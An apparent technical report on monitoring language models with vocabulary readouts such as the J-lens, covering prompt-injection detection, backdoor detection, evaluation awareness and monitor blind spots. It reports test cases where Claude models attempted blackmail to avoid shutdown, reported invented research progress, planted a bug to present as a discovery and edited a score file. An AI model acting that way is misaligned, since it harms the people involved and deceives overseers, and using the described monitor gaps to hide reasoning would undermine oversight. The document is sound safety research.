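A developer can monitor a model with vocabulary readouts in three ways that tolerate very different amounts of error. In an audit, an investigator reads word lists from a few transcripts to find hypotheses worth testing. A wrong lead wastes some time, so a readout that is right one time in five can still be useful. An automatic monitor reads every conversation and raises an alarm when a watched word such as "fraud" passes a threshold. Most conversations are innocent, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real cases. The most demanding use is certifying that something is absent, such as the model's suspicion that the conversation is a test. An empty list then counts as evidence of absence, so any concept that the readout can't show may be missed.

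| Distortion | Suggesting hypotheses | Automatic alarms | Certifying absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | The same unrelated words turn up in case after case | Watched words with high offsets cause alarms on innocent inputs | Words with low offsets rarely reach the list, even if the concept is present |
| Outlier dimensions | Common words crowd out informative ones | A cut-off by rank misses rarer words, mostly in the last layers | A list of words like "the" and "of" looks empty |
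| Massive activations | The first token gives nearly the same list for any text | The affected positions always cause an alarm or never do | The affected positions give no evidence either way |
| Changes in scale | Little effect, because the order stays the same | One probability threshold is too strict at some layers and too lax at others | A flat readout makes every concept look improbable |
| Representational drift | Early layers give nonsense | The monitor misses real cases and raises random alarms | The concept may lie along a direction the lens doesn't read |

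### Detecting prompt injections

Many of these errors are the same for every input, so a monitor can avoid them by comparing readouts across inputs instead of interpreting the words. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" (2023) used this approach to detect prompt injections. Pythia 12B answered nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. For each question, standard outlier detectors received the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. The detectors were fitted to clean questions only, then tested on whether they could pick out the attacked ones.

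The usual score for such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked prompt looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the better of the two detectors, the tuned lens scored 1.00 on five of the tasks, where the logit lens ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. On three sets of science questions, the tuned lens scored only 0.64 to 0.81. The attack was also less effective on these questions, and the model still answered many of them correctly.

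Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test with their low-rank lenses. On the five easy tasks, the average AUC was 0.997 at every model size. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.80 on one set of science questions, compared with 0.68 for the logit lens, and 0.67 on another, compared with 0.56.

The words probably contributed little to these results. A baseline in the 2023 experiment used no vocabulary and only measured how far a middle-layer state lay from the states of clean prompts. It reached 1.00 on six of the nine tasks, and the tuned lens beat it on only one. An outlier detector also responds to anything unusual, and real conversations vary much more than clean questions from a single benchmark, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use could be far higher.

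### Audits of Claude and of deliberately misaligned models

An audit that uses a vocabulary readout depends on which words appear in it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes six cases from Anthropic's alignment tests in which the J-lens showed assessments that the model's output did not reveal. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The top words at the passage about the affair included "leverage" and "scandal", and "threat" and "survival" appeared at the shutdown announcement. The readout also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

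The emails alone could explain most of these words, since a human reading them would think of leverage too. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether the suspicion of a test affected the model's behaviour. They chose 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", that had reached the top 20 somewhere in six versions of the prompt. They then removed these tokens' J-lens directions from the middle layers at every position and ran each version 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The number of runs in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

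The first change is partly a direct effect of the removal. These directions make the model write words like "scenario", so removing them would suppress its statement of suspicion even if the suspicion survived elsewhere. The rise in blackmail is better evidence. If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would occur in the altered runs only about once in 10,000 times. But removing 28 directions everywhere could also impair the model's judgement in general. Removing 28 equally strong directions for unrelated words would test this. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion was at most one reason for its good behaviour.

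In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its reply and reported invented progress instead. The lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" within the fabricated results.

The other four cases come from tests of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, after failing to find a bug in a codebase, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In a second case, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic". A forum commenter objected that some words in this example look like guesses at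 upcoming text, since "improved" was the next word. The commenter also noted that what the model had already written was enough to make a reader suspicious.

Anthropic also applied the lens to two models it had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cater to the biases of the reward models used in training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words appeared even on ordinary prompts, so they would be good leads for an investigator who didn't know what was wrong. They could also trigger an automatic alarm, but only if they rarely appear in the readouts of well-behaved models.

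### Tests with known answers

Hand-picked cases can't provide an error rate. A participant in a 2026 forum discussion of the J-lens tried to measure one on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice questions that it couldn't reliably work out, such as counting problems, each with a planted hint toward a wrong option. The task was to detect whether the model had followed the hint or resisted it. Every prompt contained a hint, so detecting its presence didn't help, and the participant discarded all examples whose written reasoning mentioned it. The participant chose a set of telltale words using two phrasings of the hint, then used them to classify 282 examples with three other phrasings. The lens at layer 20 did no better than a simple word counter on the transcript. The test covered only one property in one small model, and the participant still considered the lens useful for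 suggesting hypotheses.

Awareness of being tested is a more important target for monitoring, because models increasingly notice tests without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

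Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. This gave them known answers for testing detectors. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the rate of the symbol to below 1 per cent, so the symbol responded to the model's belief. They built three kinds of detector from the original model, which had never learned the symbol's meaning. Linear probes score a hidden state with a weighted sum of its coordinates. Activation oracles are copies of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The J-lens detector compares the probability of words about evaluation with that of words about deployment. The table gives the AUC of the best detector of each kind just before the model began to reason.

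| Test set | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The BBH result is weak evidence about hidden awareness because the first word of every BBH prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol on its own with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median for the J-lens is 0.66. That figure comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout. Another, the Anthropic readout, had a median of only 0.53.

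Even the AUC of 0.82 on WildChat is less useful than it sounds. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would catch only 15 per cent of the cases. With an AUC of 0.997, as in the prompt-injection test, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch 94 per cent.

The detectors may do somewhat better on real awareness than on this symbol. The symbol tracked cues that a prompt was a test question, but not suspicions about the purpose of a request, which matter more in safety tests. The training may also have moved some of the directions that a lens fitted to the original model depends on.

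*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports the J-lens family's strongest result in tests where the answers are known. The method looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on, by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, it subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the directions in which the change writes most strongly, and turns them into word lists. With the J++-lens, the first ten words of the combined list included one that named the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 settings, all based on Qwen3.5-4B.

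The plain J-lens was less successful because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. For example, one model brought up whales whenever a code appeared in the prompt. The best whale-related word had a median rank of 7 across the layers with the J-lens, compared with 48 with the logit lens. In the list that combined all the layers, however, the J-lens ranked the word 43rd because the unrelated tokens had accumulated points at every layer. The logit lens ranked it 28th, and the J++-lens ranked it first.

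Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The lens had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but not that a trigger disabled them. No method in the paper found the backdoor in every variant designed to hide it.

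An auditor who reads the lists separately may also find a suspicious word by chance, because there are 384 lists, 16 for each of 24 layers. If the lists were random and independent, a given word from the vocabulary of 72,558 would appear in the top ten of at least one list 5 per cent of the time, and at least one of fifteen suspicious words would do so 55 per cent of the time. Combining the lists before looking for the target, as the paper does for its main score, greatly reduces this risk.

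### What no geometric correction recovers

Correcting the geometry helps only with content that lies along the direction of some token. Gurnee and colleagues approximated the hidden states of Sonnet 4.5 with small sets of J-lens vectors, typically about 25 at a time. These sets never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did.

The small readable part can still strongly affect what the model says. The researchers also used their split of concept vectors into a J-lens part and a remainder to study what the model can report. The J-lens part combined 16 vectors and held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They told the model to think of an item from a category and name it. When they swapped the J-lens part of the chosen item for that of another item, the new item reached the top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainders,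 scaled to the same size, did so in only 5 per cent, and in none when the researchers held the J-lens coordinates fixed.

A J-lens is therefore a good guide to what the model can report, but a monitor also has to find information that the model uses and can't report. On multihop questions, swapping the remainder changed some answers. Another forum participant injected only the remainders of concept vectors into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model never named the concepts, but a different interpretability tool identified them almost every time. The injections were artificial, so hidden content that arises naturally may be harder to find.

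Sonnet 4.5 can also use a property whose name never appears in the readout. In one test, the model was given one of two questions and then a passage about past events. When it had to predict the next word, it chose one in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. The word did appear when the model had to say when the events took place. A monitor watching for "past" would have found the property only when the model had to name it.

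Removing the ten leading J-lens directions over a band of layers barely affected performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and extracting answers from a text, but accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero. A harmful behaviour that works like a quick classification might therefore not appear in the word lists. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same concern about sufficiently practised misbehaviour.

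The readout can also show only a limited number of concepts at once. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the readout's top 25 at any given comma, even counting every middle layer. A concept can therefore drop out of the readout while the model can still retrieve it from earlier positions. When the words were related, the readout also included words that had not occurred in the text, such as "whale" and "submarine" after the single word "shark". A watched word can therefore appear just because the text mentions something related.

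Instructions may be harder to read than concepts. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state after prompts with 15 worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, minus the average after prompts without examples. Adding it to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without the examples. Even vectors that worked more than 90 per cent of the time gave incoherent word lists through the logit lens, with fragments such as "deo" and "aber". In each of the six models, on average at most 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. This makes sense if the vector encodes something like "name the capital" and later layers compute which capital it is.

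Nadaf also reports that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded but the logit lens did not find the answer at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital in up to 88 per cent of cases, while the lens ranked it in the top ten in at most 5.6 per cent. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the lens was applied to runs without the function vector. The lens also did best at the last layer, where it shows the model's own prediction and there is no distortion to correct. Applying it to the steered runs raised the figure only to 7.8 per cent, so the missing vector isn't the whole explanation. The scoring may also contribute, because a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first token immediately.

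In a check with a trained translation, 13 of 14 such gaps remained. But the translation could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, and Nadaf trained it to minimize the squared difference from the final state. A full tuned lens can also mix coordinates, so the check doesn't rule out drift.

A small neural network trained on the hidden states recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Nadaf also trained a control network on shuffled labels, which prevented several false conclusions. For the colours of objects, the first network had the right colour in its top ten at least 82 per cent of the time in every model, but the control did as well or better, because there are so few common colours that a network can succeed without using the hidden state.

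A readout that shows no sign of a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model's hidden layers encode a suspicion that it is being tested, and that the readout shows this suspicion in 60 per cent of cases where it exists and 1 per cent where it doesn't. If the readout shows nothing, the probability of suspicion falls only from 10 to 4.3 per cent. Reading more layers won't help much if the suspicion lies outside the token directions in all of them. The auditor must also estimate the 60 per cent figure from cases like the one they are worried about, and such cases are usually scarce.

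### Checking one readout

Suppose an agent has to improve a system's performance score, and just before it edits the results file, the J-lens ranks "fake" sixth at one of five chosen layers. An auditor has records of 2,000 sessions in which agents edited such files honestly and 200 in which they made up data. These figures are invented, but the procedure works for any readout.

1. Fix the word, layers, position and cut-off before collecting results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, "fake" would reach the top ten of at least one of five random lists 0.05 per cent of the time. With 28 watched words and 500 positions, a chance hit somewhere would be almost certain.
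2. Apply the same reading to the honest sessions and to the suspicious transcript with its words shuffled. "Fake" reaches the top ten in 60 honest sessions, or 3 per cent. If it also appears after shuffling, individual words in the text are enough to produce it.
3. Remove the offset by subtracting the token's average score at the same layer and kind of position, estimated from further honest sessions. "Fake" averages 6.1 there with a standard deviation of 0.8, and scores 8.5 here, three standard deviations higher. Compare it with equally common words, since a general shift towards rarer words would raise them all. At this cut-off, 20 of the 2,000 honest sessions still cause an alarm. That is 1 per cent, although a normal distribution would give 0.13, so it's safer to measure the rate than to assume it.
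4. Read the same states with a second lens. If two lenses each gave 1 per cent false alarms independently, they would agree on only 0.01 per cent of honest sessions. Here they agree on 12 sessions, or 0.6 per cent, because they read the same states with the same output matrix.
5. Give the text up to that point to a word counter or classifier, and set its threshold to the same 0.6 per cent. The two lenses catch 120 of the 200 dishonest sessions and the text method catches 110, including 100 of the same ones. The lenses therefore add only 20 sessions.
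6. Replay the suspicious session 200 times from just before the edit. The agent makes up data in 80 runs. Setting the state's component along "fake" to its average in honest sessions reduces this to 40, while doing the same with equally strong directions for unrelated words leaves it at 78. The direction affects the behaviour, though this doesn't prove that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

If the causal test fails, the auditor may have intervened at the wrong layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues helped models answer two-step questions by adding missing information to the residual stream. On an 8-billion-parameter model, intervening at a layer chosen with their lens gave 61 per cent of the largest possible improvement, against 34 per cent for the last layer. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 82 and 66 per cent. The lens was useful for choosing a layer, but it did not reliably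 identify the best one.

Finally, the auditor checks the false-alarm rate against the expected base rate. If one session in 10,000 involves made-up data, a million sessions contain 100 real cases. The two lenses catch 60 of them and raise about 6,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.006 per cent while the lenses still caught those 60 cases. To establish such a low rate with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor would need about 50,000 honest sessions with no alarms.

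These figures are for one position per session. If the monitor read 500 positions and its errors were independent, it would raise an alarm in 95 per cent of honest sessions. The readout is still a good starting point for an audit, because it rarely appears at a given position in an honest session and changing the direction changes the model's behaviour. Its absence doesn't establish that a session is honest, since the lenses miss 80 of the 200 dishonest sessions.

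### Running cost

Reading a model at every layer can take more computation than running it. For a model with $L$ layers, states of width $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, producing one token takes about $24Ld^2$ operations, leaving out attention over long texts and the final scoring. A full J-lens readout at one layer takes $2d^2$ operations for the matrix and $2dV$ for the scores. Reading $K$ layers therefore adds a fraction

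$$\frac{K(2d^2+2dV)}{24Ld^2} = \frac{K(d+V)}{12Ld}.$$

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Reading one layer adds 17 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, and reading all 24 takes about four times as much computation as running it. Large models have a smaller vocabulary relative to their size, so each reading adds proportionally less. In a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, reading one layer adds 1.7 per cent, and reading 24 adds 42 per cent.

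Watching a fixed set of words takes much less computation, because a developer can calculate their J-lens directions in advance. Each word then needs one dot product per layer. Watching 1,000 words at five layers adds 1.7 per cent to the computation on GPT-2 Medium and 0.06 per cent on the larger model. A 2026 forum post reports timing tests on GPT-2 Medium in which the slowdown never fell below about 1.2 per cent, however few words were watched.

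This shortcut no longer ranks the watched words against the full vocabulary. Applying softmax to the watched words alone doesn't replace that ranking, because their probabilities must sum to one. If all the words concern violence, even a question about the weather will seem to be about some kind of violence. Raw dot products avoid this problem, but they grow with the length of the hidden state vector. Restoring the lens's own normalization removes that effect and adds another 0.1 per cent of overhead per layer on the larger model. A separate threshold for each word and layer then corrects for the offsets.

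A lens has to be fitted only once for each version of a model. The same post fitted a J-lens for GPT-2 Medium on 100 passages in 40 minutes with one graphics processor. The error shrank with the square root of the number of passages, so halving it takes four times as many passages. Trained translators need more memory. On the smallest GPT-2, Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced peak memory use from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes by comparing only the 256 most probable tokens. They also ran eight training steps for lenses on a 405-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 96 graphics processors. This shows that such training is feasible, but not how accurate the finished lenses would be.

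Human review could easily cost more than the computation. At the false-alarm rate in the worked example, a million sessions produce about 6,000 alarms. If each takes a person five minutes to check, finding the 60 real cases takes about 500 hours.
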